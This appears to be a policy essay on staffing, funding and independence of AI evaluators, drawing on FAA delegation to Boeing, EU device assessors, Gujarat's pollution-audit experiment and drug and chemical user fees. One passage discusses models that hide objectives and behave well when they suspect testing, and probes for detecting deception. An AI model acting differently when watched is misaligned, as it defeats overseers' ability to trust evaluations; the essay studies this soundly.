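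Politics seems to explain the silence better than a lack of money or staff does, though nobody in the administration has given a reason. CAISSI had published its reports on a small budget, and putting a finished report on a website costs almost nothing. Staffing could be part of the explanation, since the departures may have left too few people to finish any reports. But the White House has been just as quiet about its own work. It finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. It also hasn't said how it will monitor the safety pact it made with AI companies.

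### Why a sincere evaluation can miss the danger

Even a well-funded body with a clear law, full access and political support would have to decide which questions to put to a model. The easiest choice is a public benchmark, a ready-made set of questions that anyone can use. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how well six of these cover the dangers listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They had a language model classify all 194,955 questions, after checking its judgment on 597 that human experts had labelled. It agreed with the experts well, though not perfectly. They then grouped the results under the Code's main risks:

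| Systemic risk | Questions related to it | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

These figures overstate the true coverage. Coverage of manipulation looks high because the researchers included questions on bias and on "hallucination", which an ordinary exam question can count as testing if the model answers it wrongly. Only 642 questions dealt with persuasion or deception, and only 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 were about misalignment, and most of those came from philosophy exams and tested whether the model knew ethical theories. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do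 AI research on its own.

The 2025 study by Prandi and colleagues covered broad public benchmarks, so its results don't show that developers ignore these dangers. It left out more specialised benchmarks, including a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used. Developers also build private tests for weapons and hacking. Testers now have better tools than they did when the study was done, particularly for measuring cyber capability.

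Free AI safety tests provide almost no information about catastrophic risks. This is more worrying for a poor regulator than for a rich developer, because good tests for those risks are expensive to build. An office with little money will be tempted to run the free tests, which produce an impressive number of results.

Some dangers may escape any test that only observes what a model does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, distinguish between showing that something is present and showing that it is absent. If a model breaks into a practice network, the tester knows that it can. But a model that has a hidden objective and behaves well whenever it suspects a test will leave the same record as a model with no hidden objective, so an evaluator can't use clean results to tell the two apart, however many tests they run.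 Researchers have seen models behave differently when they could distinguish a test from real use, which gives the worry some basis.

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, policies and voluntary schemes and argue that many of them presume evidence of this kind that outside testers can't get. Their argument depends partly on a demanding reading of the law. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but not to prove that a model has no hidden aims, so a developer can comply and still be uncertain. Officials or the public may mistake a clean test result for that proof. For narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased in a particular way, Seth and Sankarapu think ordinary testing is often good enough.

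Seth and Sankarapu suggest that evaluators should also look inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect, for example, deceptive responses. In one set of experiments cited by Seth and Sankarapu, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. Outside testers rarely have the access to a model's internals that probes require, and Seth and Sankarapu admit that such methods aren't yet sufficient on their own.

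Even a small error rate can also produce many false alarms. Suppose one response in a thousand is deceptive. Out of 100,000 responses, a probe would catch about 97 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. Someone who knows enough about the model to tell which flags are real would have to examine each one.

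## Assessors chosen and paid by the firm they assess

Most of the people who know a frontier model well enough to judge such a result work for the company that built it. Aircraft and medical implants present the same difficulty, and regulators that can't hire enough specialists have long borrowed the industry's. Some let a firm's employees act for the government while staying on the firm's payroll. Others make the firm hire an outside assessor. Both arrangements leave the regulator with a smaller job, checking the checkers, and both give the expert a reason to please the firm. (A government can also use research centres that it funds itself, but then it has to find the money.)

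### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of every American airliner before it enters service. For more than 50 years, it has delegated parts of this work to engineers in the industry. The FAA used to appoint these delegates itself, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. A programme that the FAA created in 2005 and fully introduced in 2009 let experienced manufacturers appoint and manage the delegates. Boeing's managers and advisers then acted as intermediaries between the delegates and the FAA's specialists, which spared the specialists many inquiries.

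The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 employees for about 1,500 Boeing delegates, or one for every 33. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and only six of those were senior.

The FAA had intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included safety documents for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. A single faulty sensor could activate it. MCAS contributed to two crashes,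 in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

Boeing's delegates had known about several of the problems:

- In 2013, a delegate approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and more pilot training.
- In 2016, a delegate asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that this broke no requirement and made minor adjustments, and nobody passed the concern to the FAA.
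- Several delegates knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic". They did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegates who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A former delegate told the *Seattle Times* that under the old system, engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. The former delegate believed the new system had removed this check.

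A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and Boeing's delegates were not adequately independent.

The House committee said the FAA delegated so much because it lacked staff. Overwork probably also made its remaining oversight worse. In 2015 the inspector general reported that the FAA's findings about delegates often concerned paperwork errors rather than safety, which fits Lipsky's account of overloaded officials. But more overseers would not necessarily have learned of concerns that delegates had no duty to report. The committee also found that senior FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, and hiring more engineers would have done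 little to prevent that.

### The safety record behind delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to the safety record of US airlines. From 2010 to 2018, they had one passenger death in more than 90 million flights. The FAA said in 2018 that the fatality rate had fallen by 95 percent over two decades. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too, because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than most civil servants could.

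Taking the work back would also greatly increase the government's workload. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. If each activity took the same effort, the government would have nearly 17 times as much work if it did them all itself.

The record is weaker evidence for the 2005 programme than it looks. Better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance contributed to the record, and many planes flying in those years had designs the FAA approved under the older system. The count also covers only US airlines, so the two MAX crashes, which happened abroad, would not have changed it.

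Even so, bad decisions in aviation are usually discovered. Regulators grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and investigators could recover the wreckage and trace the fault. An AI regulator that delegated its evaluations might have no smaller disasters like these to learn from.

### What changed after the crashes

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which requires the FAA to approve new delegates individually and manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The FAA can also impose larger penalties on manufacturers that put undue pressure on delegates, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Earlier penalties had been small for a company of Boeing's size. In 2015, Boeing paid $12 million to settle a group of enforcement cases, including some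 in which delegates had represented Boeing's interests instead of the FAA's. It later paid $1.21 million in a settlement that was partly over pressure on delegates.

The act also set up an expert panel. According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), 44 of the panel's 53 recommendations were for Boeing alone and seven for the FAA alone. Congress kept delegation but tried to make the delegates more independent. The inspector general still lists two of its own 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule that let Boeing certify the MAX as a changed version of a 1967 plane.

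The FAA also tested whether it could trust Boeing with a narrower job, the final check on each new plane before delivery. It had taken this job away from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued the airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The two reached similar findings, and in July 2026 the agency gave Boeing the whole job back (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

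Comparing a delegate's results with the regulator's own is a much better basis for trust than reading the delegate's procedures. But Boeing knew the FAA was watching during this comparison, which gave its inspectors every reason to be strict. The restored power also covers individual aircraft, not the approval of designs, as Airways points out. MCAS was a design flaw, so even a perfectly built MAX would have had it.

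### Breast implants and the shortage of device assessors

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a riskier medical device chooses and pays an outside assessor, called a "notified body", and can sell the device once that body certifies it. National authorities approve the organisations that act as notified bodies.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the implants or PIP's business records.

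The court held that EU law did not generally require TÜV Rheinland to do any of these things, although an assessor had to act if it saw signs that a device might not comply. PIP had deliberately deceived its assessor, so the case doesn't prove that the fee made TÜV Rheinland lenient, but it does show how little a paid assessor could do while still following the rules.

EU rules adopted in 2017 required assessors to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to rotate their lead auditors. Manufacturers had to provide stronger clinical evidence. All notified bodies had to apply for approval again and pass a tougher examination, but manufacturers still chose and paid these bodies.

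When the rules took effect in May 2021, authorities had approved only about 20 notified bodies, fewer than half as many as under the old law. By the European Commission's count, manufacturers had submitted about 8,000 applications and received about 2,000 certificates by October 2022. Many manufacturers added to the backlog by applying late or sending incomplete files.

The EU repeatedly postponed its deadlines. It had already delayed the rules by a year because of the pandemic. Certificates under the old law were due to expire by May 2024, but in 2023 the EU gave the highest-risk devices until the end of 2027 and most others until the end of 2028, on certain conditions. It also extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests, in 2022 and again in 2024. Officials feared that hospitals would otherwise run out of devices. Patients therefore kept getting devices that had passed only the old law's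 weaker checks, partly because the EU had raised its standards for assessors faster than assessors could meet them.

### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether paying assessors differently makes them more honest comes from Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied the private auditors who measured pollution at the state's factories. (They ran this experiment alongside the one that doubled inspections.)

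Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify them for false reports, and no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently skipped at least part of the measuring. The regulator did not trust the reports and barely looked at them.

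The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
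- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could measure how inaccurate the auditors' reports there were. For particles in smoke, auditors reported 73 percent of plants as being between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

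The new system cut that share by about 80 percent, to between 5 and 6 percent, but didn't make the auditors completely honest. At plants in the new system, they still placed 39 percent of smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat readings.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants where the pool paid them. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better auditors joining the new system. These firms already knew how to measure pollution correctly, and they reported it much more often when an honest report could no longer lose them business.

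The plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It ordered closures or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The size of the average reduction is somewhat uncertain, because it shrinks by a third or more if the most extreme readings are capped.

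Every plant in the new system got all four changes together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of them, though some results hint at their separate effects. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply at the start of the second year, just as bonuses for accuracy began, then continued to fall as it had before. That suggests the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after a surprise repeat visit to one of their plants, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

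Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but did not expect a repeat visit could take the money without doing better audits. Auditors who expected repeat visits but were not assigned to firms would still compete for clients who wanted lenient reports. This reasoning about incentives is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

The researchers put the scheme's extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner water and air at about $7,300, though they admit that the benefit estimate rests on strong assumptions. Research funds paid for the central pool, so a government copying the scheme would have to find that money itself or collect it from industry. Two years may be too short to reveal the scheme's weaknesses, such as collusion between auditors and the people who repeat their readings.

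### How AI evaluators get access and money

Outside evaluation of AI is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and products. Developers that share more usually do so under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published. The public can't easily tell whether a bad result was softened or withheld.

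Even an unpaid evaluator may feel this pressure, because it needs access to unreleased models to do its work and attract staff, and a developer can decline to renew that access. The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. A Gujarati auditor who lost one factory could look for another, but an AI evaluator that offends two or three companies may have hardly anyone left to evaluate.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people observe a cooling-off period before moving between developers and auditors. They also call for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. In Gujarat, a power to disqualify auditors already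 existed but did little good, because the regulator wasn't comparing their reports with anything. An auditor of auditors would therefore need to repeat some of the auditors' work.

In principle, a second team can repeat an AI evaluation by running the same test on the same model. This would catch a false score or a test that never took place, but not a badly chosen test. Paying assessors for accuracy has the same limitation, and basing their pay on agreement between two teams could discourage the first team from trying an original test.

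Better incentives also can't make up for poor access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At each higher level, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the first level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

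### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit private AI auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. Fees from developers that opt in would fund the system. One reason the paper gives for using private auditors instead of direct testing by agencies is that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the agencies' independence and expertise.

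If the clearinghouse assigned auditors, developers couldn't pick friendly ones, and central funding could stop developers from rewarding them. The Gujarat package included both changes, along with repeat tests and pay for accuracy. Those last two aren't among the proposal's main recommendations, although government oversight of the auditors could include them. A clearinghouse with only assignment and central payment might plausibly work, but the experiment can't show that those two changes would have been enough without the others.

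A clearinghouse funded by opt-in fees has a further weakness, because a developer that expected a bad report could decline to join unless customers, insurers or the government insisted on an audit. The developers that did join would probably be those with the least to hide. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants could not leave the new system to get a friendlier auditor, and the state could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. Britain's AI Security Institute has public money but no right of access, and developers have at times declined to give it their new models.

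The EU has stronger legal tools for such a scheme. Its AI Office can appoint outside experts and compel access, so an assessor need not depend on the developer for the job or the fee. The Office would still need staff who could choose good experts and recognise weak work.

Random assignment may also work less well for AI than for factory emissions. Any qualified auditor could measure particles at any plant, but an AI evaluator may need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a lot about each client, as in financial auditing. A longer assignment reduces how often auditors must learn a new client's systems, but gives them more time to become attached to the client.

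### Whether there are enough assessors

Brundage and colleagues list expanding the auditing profession quickly without lowering its quality as one of their four most urgent challenges. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from this expansion, but the need is plausible. Auditors have to understand model evaluation, security and how companies make decisions, and the developers they audit compete to hire many of the same people.

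Outside assessors don't reduce the number of experts the work requires. In the earlier example with invented numbers, each reviewer has 750 hours a year for reviews, so reviewing 20 filings at 1,500 hours each would take 40 people. If outside assessors did all the reviews at the same pace and the government repeated a fifth of them, as in Gujarat, the repeat reviews would take another eight people. The public payroll would fall from 40 to eight, but the total would rise to 48. A regulator with four reviewers could repeat two of the 20 assessments each year.

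Private auditors can recruit more easily than the civil service because they can pay more. They would probably hire many people from the developers, and some would later want to go back. Cooling-off periods, which protect independence, would therefore shrink the supply of auditors, at least at first. High accreditation standards would have the same effect, as the EU found with medical devices.

If a law required an audit before release but there were too few auditors, developers would have a good case for postponing the requirement. If the law let them release models while they waited, the audit could become a formality, completed after the danger had already arisen. Legislators could start accrediting auditors a few years before audits become mandatory, but few firms will train staff for work that a later vote might postpone.

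## Fees on industry and the power to withhold approval

A firm's attitude to a slow regulator depends largely on whether it can sell its product while it waits. Under an approval regime, it can't sell the product until a regulator or an approved body has cleared it. Under a notification regime, it tells the regulator about the product and may go ahead unless the regulator objects. An approval regime might therefore give an industry a reason to want its regulator well staffed. A levy, a compulsory payment by regulated firms to fund their regulator, would let the industry pay for the staff.

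### Why a firm might want its regulator funded

The argument has five steps:

1. A regulator with too few staff works slowly.
2. Under an approval regime, slow work delays the firm's sales.
3. The delay costs the firm more than its share of the missing staff would.
4. The firm therefore supports a bigger budget for the regulator, and would rather pay part of it than wait.
5. Legislators provide money more readily when the industry asks for it or pays it.

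Under a notification regime, a firm can release its product if the regulator doesn't object in time. Slow reviews therefore don't delay the release, and the firm is better off if the regulator stays underfunded.

The third step seems to hold for frontier AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. The Institute for Progress estimated that a fully equipped American testing centre would cost $84 million a year, or about $17 million per developer if they split it equally. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a week's delay to a new model cost a large developer about €29 million. That developer would gain from paying a year's share if the extra staff brought one release forward by a week. But if it could release the model without approval, its $17 million would only bring it closer scrutiny.

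The first and fourth steps are weaker. An overloaded office can avoid delays by reading less, as Lipsky's officials did. A firm that does have to wait may lobby for an easier test instead of more funding for the regulator. American chemical makers have had to wait for the EPA's decisions since 2016, and despite their complaints, the agency still lacks the staff it says it needs.

### Drug approval in the United States

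The United States has regulated new drugs under both regimes. A 1938 law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency acted. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

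In 1962, Congress changed the law to require companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and to get FDA approval before selling it.

The FDA also had to apply the new standard of effectiveness to drugs it had cleared since 1938. Companies could keep selling these during the review, so they had no reason to speed it up. With help from the National Academy of Sciences, the agency had dealt with most of some 3,400 products by 1984, 22 years after the law passed, and had found more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

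Delays in reviewing new drugs hurt the companies. The law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, but by 1991 the average review took 33 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patients were waiting too, and in October 1988 AIDS activists besieged the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments.

Drug companies resisted proposals for fees in the 1980s, partly because they feared that the government would cut the FDA's ordinary budget by the same amount. They accepted the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 because it prevented most such cuts and because the FDA promised faster decisions. By 1997, the agency was to decide on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 percent of priority applications within six.

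Companies paid fees for each application, factory and product. The fee for a full application started at $100,000 and rose to $233,000 by 1997. The FDA planned to use the money to add about 600 people to a review staff of roughly 1,300. By 2001 the average review took 19 months, KFF Health News reports.

In 2003, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and several colleagues concluded that approval times depended on how many staff the FDA had, and found little sign that it mattered whether fees or taxes paid for them. Congress could probably have achieved much the same speed with taxes. The fees won the industry's support for spending that Congress had not provided when reviews were slow. But the companies were paying for faster decisions, and deciding faster can make decisions worse.

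### What the deadlines did to safety

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) looked for this effect. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the study used approval times for every "new molecular entity" (a drug with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Once the deadlines applied, approvals bunched in the last weeks before them.

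Drugs that the FDA approved in the final two months before a deadline had more safety problems later. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times those of drugs approved at other times, and their odds of receiving the most serious type of safety warning were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the true value of the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 28.

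Difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them might be approved near the deadline even if nobody rushed. But the comparison group also included drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines, and many of those must have been difficult too.

FDA officials replied that the study's data contained errors and that they could not reproduce its main result after correcting them. Carpenter and colleagues maintained that the pattern survived the corrections. In 2012 Carpenter and other researchers published a larger study that again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. It suggested that this happens because deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review, when the agency consults its outside advisers.

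The overall record is less alarming. GAO found in 2002 that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons about 3.1 percent of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and about 3.5 percent of those approved from 1993 to 2000. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to drugs that were later withdrawn. These findings are compatible with the result on deadlines, because a regulator may do more good than harm by working faster and still make its worst decisions in the last few weeks before a deadline.

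The balance could be different for AI. A company can stop selling a drug, but a developer can't recall copies of a model's weights that it has published or that somebody has stolen.

The FDA could charge fees without having deadlines, but the industry agreed to the fees in return for the deadlines. No law requires the FDA to meet its deadlines, KFF Health News points out, and a drug doesn't go on sale if the agency misses one. The pressure to meet them comes from the fee programme, which expires every five years unless Congress renews it. At the first renewal, in 1997, Congress shortened the standard review to 10 months, Harvard Magazine reports.

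### Pesticides before and after 1988

In 1972 Congress ordered the EPA to re-register the pesticides already on the market, which meant checking them against newer safety standards. The agency was supposed to finish in about four years. GAO reported in 1986 that the EPA had not finished reassessing any of the roughly 600 active ingredients. Manufacturers could keep selling their products in the meantime, so they had little reason to complain about the delay.

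In 1988 Congress introduced a fee for each active ingredient and an annual fee for each product, and set a nine-year timetable with a deadline for each stage. The EPA made its last re-registration decisions in 2008. By then it had ruled on 384 groups of related ingredients, and another 229 groups had lost their registrations, many because manufacturers had stopped supporting them.

We cannot tell from this history how much of the apparent success came from the fees alone, because Congress changed several things besides fees and deadlines in 1988. Manufacturers now had to find the gaps in their own safety data and commit to filling them, and a company that failed to pay or to supply the data could lose its registration. Congress also ended most of the compensation the EPA owed to owners of pesticides it banned. Before that, one big ban could have used up much of the agency's pesticide budget.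 Later laws added more deadlines and, in 2003, more fees.

The timing suggests that companies responded quickly when their own delay threatened their sales. A manufacturer that did nothing after 1988 risked losing its product, and many weak products disappeared early. A manufacturer that had paid its fees and sent in its data could keep selling however long the EPA took to read the data, and the EPA finished 11 years late.

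### The European chemicals law

The EU's 2006 chemicals law, REACH, seems to meet all the argument's conditions. One of its articles is headed "No data, no market". Companies had to register each chemical they made or imported in quantities of a tonne or more a year, and to supply more safety data for larger quantities. The European Chemicals Agency charged up to €31,000 for a registration, and for several years these fees covered most of the cost of the agency's work on the law.

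Many of the dossiers were nevertheless poor. In 2015 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment published a screening of about 1,800 dossiers on the highest-volume chemicals. More than half fell short of the legal requirements for at least one type of data. In its own checks in 2018, the agency found important information missing from about three-quarters of the dossiers it examined, though it had chosen many of them because it suspected a problem.

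The reason is that companies could enter the market without a review of the quality of their data. Before issuing a registration number, the agency checked only that the dossier was complete, and the law expressly excluded data quality from that check. A company that heard nothing within three weeks could normally go ahead. Any substantive review came later, and the law at first required it for only 5 percent of the dossiers in each tonnage band. The EU raised that share to 20 percent in 2020.

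REACH thus required approval of a company's paperwork, but on safety it was close to a notification regime. The agency processed registrations promptly, which companies had good reason to want, but they had no such reason to want it to read the dossiers closely. A bad dossier had a small chance of being reviewed, and a review usually led to a request for the missing data, which could take years to settle while the chemical stayed on sale.

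REACH got companies to submit data on more than 20,000 chemicals, far more than the American law had ever produced. But if legislators copied it for AI by letting a developer release a model once every section of its safety report was filled in, the reports would probably be prompt and complete but often inadequate.

### Who decides how much the regulator can spend

Firms that pay for their regulator may still be able to limit what it spends. From 1992 to 2008, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-chartered private companies that bought and guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. The two companies paid the office's costs, but Congress had to approve the amount every year as part of the federal budget, and both companies had powerful lobbyists.

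In 2006 the office published a report on accounting manipulation at Fannie Mae. It found that senior executives had tried to obstruct the examination by sending lobbyists to Congress. Their aims included having the office itself investigated and adding a clause to a spending bill that would reduce the office's budget until it had a new director.

In July 2008 Congress replaced the office with the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which sets its own assessments on the companies and doesn't need annual approval for its spending. The change in funding came too late to make a difference. Less than six weeks later, the agency had to take control of both companies, and the Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into them.

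The law also weakened the old office, because it allowed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to hold very little capital against losses. A better-funded regulator would have had to apply the same law. The period after 2008 is a poor test of the new funding, because the agency has been running the companies as well as supervising them. The attempt to use the spending bill is more informative, because it shows that an industry's payments don't protect a regulator if the industry can influence the people who set the total.

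Taking the funding decision away from the legislature also has a drawback, since a regulator that sets its own income has less need to justify what it does. In 2024 the US Supreme Court upheld an arrangement of this kind for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so Congress could use one for AI.

### The European platform fee

Very large online platforms in the EU pay an annual fee that covers the European Commission's costs of supervising them under the Digital Services Act. The Commission estimates these costs and divides them among the platforms, largely by number of users. The first round raised about €45 million, close to the AI Office's starting budget. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 contains no similar fee for general-purpose models, so the AI Office has to compete for money from the EU budget.

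Meta and TikTok challenged the fee in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court did not object to the fee as such, and kept the charges in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake. The supervisors did not run short of money, but the case shows why the formula for a levy should be in the law itself, or at least in a rule that the regulator has clear power to make.

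The platform fee is also capped at 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income. A platform that makes a loss pays nothing, and profitable platforms must cover its share, up to their own caps. This would be a serious flaw in a levy on AI developers, who can spend so much on computing that they report losses while building very dangerous models. A levy based on revenue or computing expenditure would avoid this problem.

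### New York's levy

New York will charge fees to large frontier developers but has not created an approval regime. The developers will share the running costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for supervising them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department can recover unpaid fees and will publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosure statement.

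A developer must file that statement in advance, but it can do so without showing that its model is safe or waiting for anyone to read its safety framework. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the statement contains the company's names and addresses and, if it is privately held, the names of its main owners. The penalty for failing to file, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day.

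Because the levy pays for the office, legislators can't say that taxpayers are unable to afford it. An office of 20 people at $350,000 each, the Institute for Progress's figure for a federal specialist, would cost $7 million, or $1.4 million for each of five developers. Companies that large are unlikely to fight over that amount.

Developers could still object to what 20 specialists might find. The five steps imply that no developer gains from a larger office, because no release depends on the office finishing its work. The office's spending must also go through the state budget, so developers could try the tactic that Fannie Mae used in Washington.

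The levy pays for the office but not for the state's attorney general, who brings the cases for the act's larger penalties. An office with plenty of reviewers could pass good evidence to prosecutors who have no time to use it, and citizens have no right to sue under the act.

Parts of New York's law could help the office grow. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Starting in January 2028, it must report to the governor and the legislature every year and can recommend changes to the law. If it publicly asks for more staff, a refusal would at least be visible.

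The laws that have passed typically do not require approval. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reviewed state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. An approval requirement may give an industry a reason to fund its regulator, but legislators first have to overcome that industry's opposition to pass one.

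### Proposals for a federal power to block models

Several 2026 proposals would give the federal government a larger role, and they differ most in what happens when the evaluator is too slow. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the federal testing centre before release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

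Khan observes that this requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". It would be a notification regime with a test attached, and a developer in a hurry would gain from a shortage of testers. Khan suggests either matching the centre's funding to the number of evaluations or giving it a limited extension when it runs late instead of letting the model through.

OpenAI did ask for more money for the centre and better pay for its staff in the same document, and it proposed that the evaluation duty start only once the centre was ready. That would avoid an unfunded mandate, but it would also let anyone who kept the centre underfunded postpone the duty indefinitely.

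OpenAI also recommends barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that wanted government customers would then have a commercial reason to want evaluations done promptly. This is an approval regime for one group of buyers, and it might be easier to enact than one covering all buyers.

In the framework it published the same month, Anthropic (2026) set out ways for an agency to stop or deter the deployment of dangerous models. The agency could act if a required evaluation was missing, or if the evaluator was not independent or had too little time or access. This provision deserves more attention than it has had, because a developer that could lose permission to deploy further models on those grounds would want its evaluators to have enough staff. The framework also suggests government money or a common industry fund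 to keep evaluators independent of any one developer. Among other safeguards against overreach, it would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk.

A confidential draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, was weaker. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators would examine developers periodically and report any catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release. No other part of the government could suspend a model. The release would go ahead unless the department acted, which it could rarely do without enough scientists and lawyers.

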